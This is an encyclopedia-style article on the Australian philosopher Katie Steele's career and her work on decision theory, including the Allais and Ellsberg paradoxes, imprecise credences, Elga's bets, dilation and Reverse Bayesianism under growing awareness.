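# Katie Steele: career and work on decisions under uncertainty

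## Education, posts and collaborators

Katie Steele is an Australian philosopher who works on decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose when they are unsure what will result. She is a professor in the School of Philosophy at the Australian National University (ANU). Much of her writing concerns public decisions that rest on unsettled science, especially climate policy, and some of it concerns what present people owe to future ones. In July 2026 the school announced that Steele and a colleague, Christian Barry, had received Laurance S. Rockefeller Visiting Faculty Fellowships at Princeton's University Center for Human Values (ANU School of Philosophy, *Members of School of Philosophy awarded important prizes*, 2026). Princeton's call for applications offered eight such fellowships, in residence from 1 September to 1 June, with decisions due by late March 2026 (PhilJobs, *Laurance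 S. Rockefeller Visiting Faculty Fellow for AY 2026-27*), so hers very probably covers the 2026-27 academic year.

### Career

According to ANU, Steele earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics (1999) and a master's in philosophy (2003) from the University of Queensland, and a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Sydney (October 2007). She then stayed in Sydney as a postdoctoral fellow at the Australian Centre of Excellence for Risk Analysis.

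Several papers from around that time deal with practical environmental choices. LSE's publication list *Steele, Katie Siobhan* includes a 2009 article with Yohay Carmel, Jean Cross and Chris Wilcox on the uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis, a method in which planners rank the options separately on each dimension of value and then combine the rankings. Another article, from 2010, is about the ethical trade-offs ecologists face in field studies. Her first article on the precautionary principle appeared in 2006, before she finished her doctorate.

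From 2008 to 2016 Steele worked in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics (LSE), rising to associate professor. Climate science became one of her main subjects there. From 2011 she was an associate of the school's Grantham Research Institute on Climate Change and the Environment, and she worked with several LSE colleagues on "Managing Severe Uncertainty", a project funded by the UK Arts and Humanities Research Council. She spent 2014–15 at the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study (SCAS) in Uppsala. SCAS's *Katie Steele* describes a research plan that turned from the logic of uncertainty to its ethics. She planned to examine what it means to decide "conservatively" under uncertainty and whether doing so is good. She also planned to study collective-action problems, such as emissions, in which the result depends on what many parties do together.

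Steele moved to ANU in 2016 and held a four-year grant there under the university's Futures Scheme. From April 2017 to December 2022 she was a co-investigator, alongside Lara Buchak, Alan Hájek, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, on "Ethics and Risk", an Australian Research Council project led by Seth Lazar. She also took part in a project on climate ethics and future generations at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. She has been an associate editor of *Philosophy of Science* and a co-editor of *Economics & Philosophy*.

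In 2021 Steele was one of two recipients of ANU's Vice-Chancellor's Award for Excellence in Advancing Research. The Australian Academy of the Humanities, one of the country's five learned academies, elected her a Fellow in 2024. Its announcement, *Academy announces 41 new Fellows* (2024), highlights her applied work on uncertainty in moral decisions and in policy decisions that draw on several sciences.

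Her latest large grant, $333,294 from the Australian Research Council, continues the work on future people. It funds "Ethics, Sustainability, and Future Generations", a project with Susumu Cato, according to ANU School of Philosophy's *Congratulations to Professor Katie Steele!* (2025). The project aims to develop new models for analysing the possible long-term consequences of a choice, and concepts that policymakers could use when weighing the future, according to the grant summary reproduced by CivicGraph.

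### The standard theory of choice

Nearly all of this work starts from orthodox decision theory, and much of it disputes that theory. Steele and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson describe the theory in *Decision Theory* (2015), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that they revised substantially in August 2025. The theory has three main parts. A person's beliefs come in degrees, called credences, which behave like probabilities between 0 and 1. The person should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. When the person learns something new, they should update their credences by a rule called conditionalisation.

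One of the entry's examples, with invented numbers, uses all three. Somebody is going for a walk and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The best outcome, a dry walk with free hands, has a utility of 1, and the worst, getting soaked, has a utility of 0. Walking with an umbrella is comfortable whatever the weather, and its utility is somewhere in between. To find it, Steele and Stefánsson look for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the person likes exactly as much as the umbrella walk, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of the best outcome, the umbrella walk has a utility of 0.75.

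If the walker's credence in rain is 0.2, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This is higher than the 0.75 for taking it, so the walker leaves it behind. But then the walker sees dark clouds. The walker's prior credence was 0.4 in dark clouds and 0.16 in both dark clouds and rain, so the credence in rain given dark clouds was 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4. Conditionalisation makes this the new credence in rain. Going without the umbrella now has an expected utility of only 0.6, so the walker should take it.

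Looking at the sky before deciding raises the walker's expected utility from 0.8 to 0.86. There is a 0.4 chance of seeing dark clouds and settling for 0.75, and a 0.6 chance of seeing a clearer sky, which lowers the credence in rain to about 0.07 and makes going without the umbrella worth about 0.93. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that someone who maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding.

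Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued for maximising expected utility, rather than, say, playing safe, by showing that the rule follows from four conditions on preferences between gambles. Completeness requires the person to be able to compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no chance of it is worth taking for a modest gain. Independence requires the person to ignore whatever two gambles have in common. Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, so a critic of the rule has to reject at least one of them.

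The best-known counterexample to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. One of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people now prefer the option that can pay $2,500. No assignment of utilities fits both answers. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 to exceed 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second requires the reverse.

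One reply is that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than winning nothing through ordinary bad luck, because of the regret, and that including this regret in the description of the options removes the inconsistency. Steele and Stefánsson point out that redescribing the options in this way can excuse any violation of the theory, so the theory would then rule out very little. Buchak, Steele's colleague on the "Ethics and Risk" project, instead changes the theory to let people differ in how readily they trade a chance of something good against a risk of something bad.

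Steele and Stefánsson also criticize the version of expected utility theory that economists know best, which Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage separated acts, which a person controls, from states of the world, which are outside the person's control. One of his central axioms is plausible only if the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking therefore cannot treat length of life as a state, since smoking affects it. It may always be possible to redescribe the problem, perhaps in terms of how the smoker's body is disposed to react, but whoever does so must already know which states the person thinks their acts do not affect. This is a problem for Savage, who wanted to infer a person's beliefs from their preferences. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory avoids the difficulty by using probabilities conditional on the act, but in his theory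 the same preferences may be compatible with more than one set of credences.

In 2010 Steele published a paper in *Theory and Decision* on the problems that arise when one choice leads to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates these problems with the story of Ulysses. He would most like to listen to the sirens without being tied up and then sail home, but he can predict that if he does listen untied, he will want to stay. Some theorists favour "resolute" choice, where an agent keeps to the plan that looked best at the start. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this makes sense if the later choice is a real one, because choosing against one's preferences at the time "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". If keeping to a plan matters to the agent, they argue, the agent's preferences should already reflect that. On their view, a rational Ulysses plans around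 what his later self will do and has himself tied to the mast.

Changing preferences are also the subject of "An Indexical Account of Lifetime Well-Being", a talk Steele gave at ANU in April 2026. According to the abstract in Luxon's (2026) announcement in *PhilSoc*, Steele holds that how well a life goes depends on whose preferences, and from what time, are used to judge it. On this view, someone deciding what is in their own interest should judge by the preferences they have when they choose. Steele contrasts this with the time-neutral account of the philosopher Krister Bykvist. One worry about an account like Steele's is that if a person of twenty-five wants adventure but expects to want security at sixty, the later preference seems to count only as far as the person cares about it at twenty-five.

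### Collaborators

Steele has written much of her work with others, in recent years most often with Stefánsson. Besides the encyclopedia entry, they wrote "Belief Revision for Growing Awareness" (*Mind*, 2021) and the short book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). PhilPeople describes the book as an introduction to limited awareness, which people have when they have not thought of every possibility that matters to their decision. ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project helped fund the book.

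Richard Bradley, a decision theorist at LSE, wrote "Making Climate Decisions" (2015) with Steele. The two also supervised doctoral work together, including a thesis in which Faria da Costa argued for using different decision models in different contexts. Bradley has defended a principle about how credences should change when a person becomes aware of new possibilities, but Steele and Stefánsson reject it. Bradley and Steele also contributed to a 2023 survey of the philosophy of climate science with Roman Frigg, Erica Thompson and Charlotte Werndl.

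Steele has worked with Werndl on whether scientists who have used data to adjust a model may use the same data again to support it. Their joint papers, published from 2013 to 2018, cover climate models, engineering models and the statistics of choosing between models.

Steele's longest-standing collaborator is Mark Colyvan. By 2007 they had written a paper on group decisions with Helen Regan and Mark Burgman, and in 2023 they published together again, on uncertainty and legal proof. "Modelling the Moral Dimension of Decisions" (2010), which they wrote with Damian Cox, belongs to a debate about whether decision theory, which ranks acts by their outcomes, suits only moral theories that judge acts by outcomes alone. One answer is that an outcome can include the fact that the agent lied to bring it about, so the utilities can reflect a moral objection to lying. Absolute prohibitions are harder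 to fit in. If killing an innocent person is ruled out whatever the stakes, many ordinary acts look forbidden because they carry a tiny chance of killing one. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the fault may lie with the moral theories, which need an account of how to rank acts under risk anyway.

Seamus Bradley worked with Steele between 2013 and 2016 on beliefs too imprecise for a single number, which philosophers often represent with a set of probability functions. The last of their papers, "Can Free Evidence Be Bad?", returns to Good's theorem. It seems irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but it also seems that a rational person may have imprecise beliefs. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Bradley and Steele report that these two ideas conflict, because Good's theorem does not hold in general under the plausible decision theories for imprecise beliefs, and free evidence may be something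 to avoid.

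## Precaution and imprecise probabilities

### What the precautionary principle adds

The precautionary principle is a family of principles that call for action against serious possible harm before the science is settled. It has wide support as a guide to environmental and health policy, though people mean very different things by it. On a weak reading, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a danger, which hardly anyone would deny. On a strong reading, nobody may do anything that might cause serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, objects that every option carries risks, so a principle that forbids them all forbids every step, "including no step at all". For example, banning a pesticide may protect a river but ruin a harvest, so the strong reading seems to rule out both banning the pesticide and allowing it.

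In *The precautionary principle*, Steele (2006) defends a modest version of the principle. She treats it as advice on how to set up a decision problem and does not think it challenges the standard rules for solving one. On her reading, decision-makers should compare each act with its feasible alternatives and list every outcome that might follow, including those that scientists are unsure about.

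An invented example shows why this might matter. A pesticide would add 20 units of value to the harvest, but it has a 5% chance of destroying a fishery worth 1,000. The expected loss of 50 outweighs the gain, so a regulator who maximizes expected utility would refuse the pesticide even without proof that it is harmful. A regulator who leaves out the fishery because the harm is unproven would wrongly value the pesticide at 20. Leaving out an alternative is also a mistake. If crop rotation would add 12 at no risk, a regulator who considers only the pesticide and the status quo would refuse the pesticide and miss the gain of 12.

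Somebody still has to decide how bad the loss of a fishery is, and who should have to prove what. On these questions, Steele thinks the precautionary principle appeals to ethical ideals associated with sustainable development. Her reading avoids Sunstein's objection that the principle leads to paralysis, since a regulator who compares alternatives counts the risks of each, including the risks of doing nothing. It is more vulnerable to the objection of emptiness, because an analyst who already lists every outcome and alternative would learn little from the principle apart from the ethical ideals, which a critic can dispute.

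The philosopher Daniel Steel wants more from the precautionary principle than Steele did in 2006, and if his project works, her account was too modest. His book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, which PhilPeople lists Steele as reviewing in 2016, sets out to interpret the principle as a decision rule clearly distinct from cost-benefit analysis. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one chapter answers the dilemma that the principle is vacuous on a weak reading and self-refuting on a strong one.

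The hardest cases for her account are those where nobody can say whether the chance of losing the fishery is 5% or 0.5%. At 0.5%, the expected loss falls to 5, so the pesticide is worth 15 and beats even crop rotation. The regulator cannot work out which probability to use by listing the outcomes properly.

### The Ellsberg urn

Daniel Ellsberg described a simple version of this predicament in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the colour of one ball and wins $90 if the bet is right. Treating dollars as utilities, the four bets have these expected values:

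| Bet | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Red | 30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| Black or yellow | 60 |

Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black-or-yellow than on red-or-yellow. They choose the bet with known odds both times, but no single probability function fits both choices. Preferring red to black requires a credence in black below 1/3. Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires a credence in black above 1/3, because yellow wins under both bets. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019), which uses a version with two urns, points out that a Bayesian has to condemn such preferences as irrational. Some people find that drastic, because knowing more about one bet than another looks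 like a good reason to prefer it.

In *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, Steele (2007) finds good reasons to represent the person's beliefs with a set of probability functions. Here the set could contain one function for each possible number of black balls, from none to 60. Some of these functions favour red and others favour black, so the set ranks neither bet above the other. This gives up the completeness condition and makes both of the usual choices permissible.

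Steele adds that the set must represent belief that is genuinely indeterminate. If the person had an exact credence in black but had trouble identifying it, one of the two usual choices would still be a mistake unless that credence was exactly 1/3.

The same set permits the usual choices, but it also permits black in the first choice and red-or-yellow in the second, so it does not explain why people who prefer the known odds usually prefer them firmly. The philosopher Isaac Levi addressed this problem by adding a second step. His first step keeps every option that at least one function in the set ranks at the top. The person may then choose among these options on grounds of security, for example by taking the one with the highest minimum. Red has a minimum of 30 against 0 for black, and black-or-yellow has a minimum of 60 against 30 for red-or-yellow, so this tie-breaker yields the usual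 choices.

Levi considered the second step harmless. Steele finds a rule of this kind very plausible, but argues that it breaks with expected utility theory more seriously than Levi allowed, and not only by leaving some options unranked. The urn example suggests that it also conflicts with the independence condition. The tie-breaker turns permission to choose either bet into a definite preference for red over black, and adding yellow to both bets reverses that preference.

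The rule can also make a choice between two options depend on a third. If the prize for red is cut to $87, the bet on red is worth 29, and the security step still selects it when the only alternative is black. If a bet on yellow is added, either black or yellow is worth at least 30, whatever the proportion of black to yellow. Red therefore fails the first step, and the person may choose black, which they rejected when the only other option was red.

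The Ellsberg choices have other explanations. *Ambiguity aversion* (Arló-Costa and Helzner 2010) gives indeterminate probabilities a larger part in explaining them than Steele does, and reports an experiment supporting a model that treats the two-colour and three-colour problems alike. Richard Bradley (2015) explains the choices without sets of probabilities, by supposing that each additional bit of chance may be worth less to a person than the bit before. For example, someone might think it equally likely that the urn holds no black balls and that it holds 60. A bet on black then offers a chance of either 0 or 2/3. The average is 1/3, the same as for red, but the person prefers a definite 1/3 to a gamble between chances. For the same reason, they prefer a definite 2/3 to a gamble between 1/3 and 1. If Bradley is right, the Ellsberg choices alone do not show that anyone's beliefs are imprecise.

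### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise credences. He begins with a case that makes them look attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and giving a range such as 0.1 to 0.8 seems more honest.

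Elga then imagines a person who is offered two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The person cares only about money, knows from the start that both offers are coming, and does not change their mind about H in between.

His main premise is that a rational person in this position accepts at least one of the bets, because accepting both guarantees $5 and refusing both brings nothing. People with exact credences always do so. If p is the credence in H, bet A is worth 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6, and bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. At least one of these conditions holds for any value of p.

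If someone's credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of bet A ranges from −5 to 12.5 and that of bet B from −7.5 to 10. The natural rule makes each bet optional, so this person may refuse both. Elga next considers rules that would prevent people from refusing both. Under one, people bet as if their credence were the midpoint of the range, here 0.45, so a ticket paying $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45. Elga finds it strange that evidence too thin to fix a credence should determine an exact price.

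The remaining rules make the second choice depend on the first. Under one, refusing bet A narrows the person's credence to between 0.6 and 0.8, so they will now want bet B. Elga replies that the refusal gave them no information about H, just as putting on a poncho should not make someone who is unsure about the weather confident of rain. Other rules require someone who refuses A to plan to accept B, or to avoid a bad sequence of choices even when each choice in it is acceptable. Elga answers with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting bet B has exactly the same consequences for her whether she refused bet A or was never offered it, so he thinks rationality cannot require her to accept B in one case and not in the other. Having rejected every rule he can think of, he concludes that rational credences are sharp.

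Elga later withdrew part of this argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he concedes that it does not apply to people who always choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility, provided they foresee their own later choices. Such a person knows that if they refuse A, they will also refuse B and end with nothing, but if they accept A, they will accept B too, because it turns a gamble into a certain $5. So they accept both.

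In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Seamus Bradley and Steele argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. They reject the requirement that a person's choices, taken together, must never be worse than another series that was open to them. Someone who refused bet A can no longer get the certain $5 when bet B is offered, and has to make the best decision from there. They also deny that the choice about A must be irrelevant to the choice about B.

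The point about relevance is correct for someone who has accepted A, since B then removes all their risk. It does not help with Sally, who holds nothing whether she refused A or never saw it. The point about timing is better, but the person knew about both bets from the start, so before refusing A they could see that refusing both was the only plan certain to do worse than another. Still, a permissive rule does not force anyone to refuse both, and Elga says he has "no additional arguments" for the premise that they must not do so. Bradley and Steele therefore show that imprecise credences are compatible with sensible choices, though they do not make it easier to believe that turning down a free $5 is sensible.

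Jake Chandler has also replied to Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that shares its title with Elga's paper, sides with Elga and therefore dismisses an argument that impartial altruists can never justify preferring one action to another.

### Dilation and free evidence

The rule that Elga excused, choosing the highest minimum, can require a person to pay to stay ignorant. Good's theorem about free evidence rules this out for people with exact credences. If they learn first, they can pick the best act for each thing they might learn, and the average of these best results is at least as high as the average result of any single act chosen beforehand.

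In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) illustrate the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds ten black balls and urn Y holds ten white ones. A coin toss selects an urn, and a bet on the ball drawn from it wins 3 for black and loses 1 for white. Taking the bet immediately has an expected value of 1. Learning which urn was selected before deciding raises the expected value to 1.5, because the person can then bet only if it is X.

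Now suppose each urn holds ten balls, with ten black and ten white in total, but the person has no idea how they are divided. The credence in black is still exactly 0.5, because any shortage of black balls in one urn means a surplus in the other. But once the person learns that the coin selected X, every function in the set updates separately, and the credence in black spreads from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. This widening, which philosophers call dilation, also happens if the person learns that the coin selected Y.

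After dilation the bet is worth anything from −1 to 3. A person who follows the highest-minimum rule would refuse it and get 0, whichever urn they heard about. Before they learn which urn it is, the bet is worth 1, so they would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid finding out.

Bradley and Steele present the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, imprecise beliefs can be rational, and every plausible decision rule for imprecise beliefs sometimes allows people to pay to avoid free evidence. The problem might instead lie in how people update their beliefs. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, they had earlier examined whether a different updating rule, or a ban on sets of credences that dilate, would help. In 2016 they keep the usual updating rule and say that dilation is not a good reason to give it up.

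Bradley and Steele picture the set of probability functions as a committee. Mrs Black is sure that all the black balls are in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. Good's theorem implies that each would want to learn which urn it is if they alone were placing the bet. It does not follow that the committee should want to learn, because Mrs Black does not control what the committee will do afterwards, when Mr White will disagree with her. She has to allow for this when judging whether to learn. Bradley and Steele call this kind of reasoning sophisticated choice, and compare it to Ulysses' decision to be tied to the mast.

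They favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every committee member rates some other option higher. After the committee learns the evidence, the rule allows it either to bet or not to bet. For Mrs Black, betting is worth 3 if the urn is X and −1 if it is Y, while refusing is worth 0. Depending on what the committee does in each case, she values learning at −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5. Paying a small fee to stay ignorant is worth slightly less than 1, which falls inside that range, so neither learning nor paying beats the other and the rule allows both.

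Bradley and Steele prove that under this rule learning free evidence is always permissible. Each member's range of values for learning includes the value of the committee following that member's advice, and by Good's theorem this is at least as good as not learning. They then replace the first of the three claims with the weaker claim that a rational person is never *required* to avoid free evidence. This is a real concession, because earlier in the paper they say that any sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay not to receive it, and their preferred rule still lets people pay to avoid it.

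Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible alternative does better. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Steele's 2010 paper on sequential choice had compared theories that relax independence with Levi's theory, which relaxes "at least" the requirement to rank all the options. They use a sequential argument against giving up independence. The Allais gambles from the previous section can illustrate the argument. Somebody might prefer the $2,500 gamble in the second choice but switch to the $2,400 on hearing that the ticket is between 1 and 34. If they foresee this, they will pay to choose before they hear. Somebody following a permissive rule that leaves options unranked never has to do that.

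The same result counts against Levi's tie-breaker. Once the person learns which urn the coin selected, both betting and refusing pass Levi's first step, and the security step selects refusing. The person foresees this and so must pay to avoid learning which urn it is. The tie-breaker explained the Ellsberg choices, but it also brings back the behaviour that Bradley and Steele wanted to avoid.

### Settling on a number

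Richard Bradley proposed a more practical approach in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). A person with imprecise credences can settle on one probability function when a decision requires one, act on it, and drop it as they learn more. When choosing, they behave like anyone else who maximises expected utility.

Someone offered Elga's bets can go wrong by settling on a probability of 0.7 when bet A arrives and 0.3 when bet B arrives, and so refusing both. In *How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss* (2021), Steele argues that Bradley's strategy does not necessarily protect a person from a series of bets over time that together guarantee a loss.

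Using a fixed method to choose the number does not always help. Suppose the set contains just two functions and the person always acts on the ordinary average of the two. The first function gives some possible evidence E a credence of 0.1, and gives H a credence of 0.8 if E is true. The second gives E a credence of 0.5, and H a credence of 0.2 if E is true. Before the person knows whether E is true, the average gives E a credence of 0.3 and "H and E" a credence of 0.09, so the credence in H given E is 0.3. But if the person learns that E is true and updates both functions before averaging again, the credence in H is 0.5.

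A bookmaker can exploit the difference. Beforehand, the person is willing to sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, with the sale void unless E is true. They are also willing to pay $3 for a ticket that pays $10 if E is true. If E is false, they lose the $3. If E is true, they make $7 on the $10 ticket but will buy back the $100 ticket for $50, so they lose $13 overall whether or not H is true.

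Steele's remedy is a geometric average. With two functions, this means multiplying the credences they assign to each possibility, taking the square root, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, "H and E" gets the square root of 0.08 × 0.10, and "E without H" gets the square root of 0.02 × 0.40. These are equal, so the credence in H given E is 0.5 both before and after the person learns E. The method works because learning E eliminates some possibilities without changing the ratios between the others.

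Geometric averaging does not work for every set of beliefs. If any credence function in the set gives a possibility zero, the average does too. Between them, Mrs Black and Mr White give zero to every combination of urn and colour, so all the averages are zero and cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Elga's objection to the midpoint rule also applies, because geometric averaging turns thin evidence into exact betting prices. One could answer that the person keeps the whole set as their state of belief and uses the average only to act. But if they must always act on the average, they lose the freedom the permissive rule gave them to choose either option.

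## Reasoning about unknown possibilities

A set of probability functions can represent a person's doubts about how likely something is, but only if the person has thought of it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to destroy prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist asks whether the moth will eat the cactus but never considers that it might eat native plants instead. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s, and it wiped out the cactus, but some of the country's other attempts to control pests with introduced species went badly.

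The conservationist has what Steele and Stefánsson call limited awareness. They count a person as aware of a possibility if the person could take it into account in the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. Early industrialists were unaware of global warming because they had no concept of it. Somebody choosing a career may also be unaware of how a job could affect their health, because they forget to consider it. Forgetting affects the decision in the same way as lacking the concept, even if one might call it a mere mistake.

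### Expansion and refinement

Awareness can grow in two ways, which the book illustrates with a tenant who is thinking of buying a flat because the rent may go up. At first the tenant considers two options, renting and buying, and two possibilities for the rent, which makes four combinations. Then the tenant realises that the landlord might sell the rented flat, which raises the number of combinations to six. This is *expansion*, because the new possibility falls outside the tenant's assumption that the flat would stay available at some rent. Next the tenant hears that interest rates might rise, which matters only if they buy. This is *refinement*, because it splits each of the three "buy" combinations in two. The total is now nine.

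Some philosophers would include a "catch-all" from the start, a proposition meaning roughly "none of the above". The sale would then have been part of the catch-all, and noticing it would be another refinement. Steele and Stefánsson leave the catch-all out of their general model, mainly because they doubt that a person could understand it. "Everything else" makes sense only against a complete list of possibilities, which the person does not have. A theorist who knows of more possibilities than the tenant could add the catch-all and say that the tenant gives it a credence of zero. But Steele and Stefánsson want to describe the decision as the tenant sees it, and some people do not suspect that they are missing anything. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), they add that even if rational people should always leave room for the unknown, philosophers should argue for this rather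 than build it into the model.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Conditionalisation covers only learning that something already under consideration is true, so it doesn't apply to the tenant's response to the possible sale. The rule has two parts. *Certainty* requires a credence of 1 in what the person has learned (P_A(A) = 1, where P_A is the person's credence function after learning A). *Rigidity* requires credences conditional on A to stay the same (P_A(B | A) = P(B | A)). The walker who saw dark clouds became certain of the clouds, while their credence in rain given dark clouds stayed at 0.4. Conditionalisation is therefore conservative, because it leaves unchanged whatever the evidence does not directly affect.

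In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a similarly conservative rule for awareness growth, which they call Reverse Bayesianism. It can be stated for any two mutually exclusive propositions A and B that are basic, meaning that they contain no "not", "and" or "or". If the person had some credence in each, then

P(A)/P(B) = P+(A)/P+(B)

where P is the person's credence function before their awareness grows and P+ is the one afterwards.

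Suppose the tenant also thinks that the new neighbours are twice as likely to be noisy as quiet. After noticing that the landlord might sell, the tenant should still think so. Credences about the rent should fall in proportion to make room for the sale. If the tenant had a credence of 0.6 in a higher rent and 0.4 in the same or a lower one, and now has a credence of 0.2 in the sale, the other two become 0.48 and 0.32. This is conditionalisation run backwards, since conditionalisation eliminates possibilities and shares out their credence among the rest in proportion. The rule does not determine whether the sale should get 0.2 or 0.5. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that restricts the new credences further.

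Defenders of the rule appeal to something like Rigidity. Karni and Vierø assume that a person's preferences, conditional on the old possibilities, do not change when new ones appear. Richard Bradley argues that a conservative person's new credences, conditional on the old possibilities, should equal their old credences. Steele and Stefánsson accept that such arguments may work within the defenders' models, where the new possibilities typically exclude the old propositions, but they deny that the rule holds in general.

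### Where the rule fails

Their first counterexample is about nineteenth-century physicists who had never thought of special relativity. One such physicist knows only Newton's theory, and has a credence of 0.1 that the measured speed of light is the same however the observer moves and 0.9 that it varies. The physicist then learns of special relativity, which implies that the speed is the same, and gives it a credence of 0.2. The credence in a constant speed should now be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28, and the credence in a varying speed 0.72. The ratio of the two credences has changed from 1:9 to 7:18, although the physicist has done nothing irrational.

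In the second example, you see your partner go into your best friend's house after telling you they would be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This lowers the probability you assign to an affair relative to the probability that they are just warm friends.

Both of these examples are expansions, but a third shows that refinement can also break the rule. A filmgoer wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy. The filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

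A defender of Reverse Bayesianism could say that the person in these cases first becomes aware of the new possibility, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be strange, because nothing would prompt the learning. The physicist's case supports them. To keep the old ratio at the first step, the physicist would have to treat special relativity as neutral about whether the speed of light varies, and nobody who understands the theory could do that.

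A more cautious rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity, gives the right result for the physicist. It requires credences to stay the same only conditional on "how things were before", so the physicist's credence in a constant speed, given Newton's theory, is still 0.1. But the rule fails for the filmgoer because every old possibility now comes in an easy and a difficult version. "How things were before" therefore covers every possibility, and the rule forbids any change to the old credences.

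The philosopher Anna Mahtani has another counterexample, which Steele and Stefánsson adopt in the book. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin land, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Your credence is 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in a lion. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The coin is still fair, so your credence in heads stays at 0.5, and the other 0.5 is now divided between a lion and Stonehenge. If your credence in a lion is now 0.4, the ratio of heads to lion goes from 1:1 to 5:4. Conditional on the old possibilities, heads or lion, your credence in a lion falls from 0.5 to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so Awareness Rigidity fails too.

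Mahtani aimed this example at a restricted version of Reverse Bayesianism in one of Steele and Stefánsson's drafts. In an early talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson had presented a restricted principle as "the proper extension of Bayesianism" to growing awareness. In the book's more modest version, the ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same if Awareness Rigidity is true of A and B and the new possibilities do not favour either one over the other. The tenant's beliefs about the neighbours meet both conditions, because noise is twice as likely as quiet whether or not the landlord sells.

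Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that the restricted principle gives no new advice, because the two conditions logically guarantee the result. But they find a use for it in scenario planning, where analysts map out a decision by combining extreme values of a few main factors, such as population growth and technological change. If the analysts do this well, later discoveries should only fill in details and leave the relative credences roughly unchanged.

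The book concludes that otherwise "more or less anything goes" when awareness grows. This seems too permissive. If the tenant responded to the possible sale by deciding that the neighbours were probably quiet, most people would want to call that a mistake, but no general rule in the book makes it one.

### Solar radiation management

People can often tell that they are missing something even if they cannot say what. The book's main example is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. One method is to inject reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has tried this on anything like the scale needed to counter climate change, and most of the side effects are unknown. Policymakers cannot list the unknown effects, but they have good reason to expect some, because new technologies have often had consequences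 that nobody foresaw.

Steele and Stefánsson allow a catch-all for people who suspect they have left out some possibilities. It covers only those suspected possibilities, which the person may be able to describe later, and not everything else that could happen. They think people can reason about it much as they reason about any vague possibility, such as "some unusual incident on the road".

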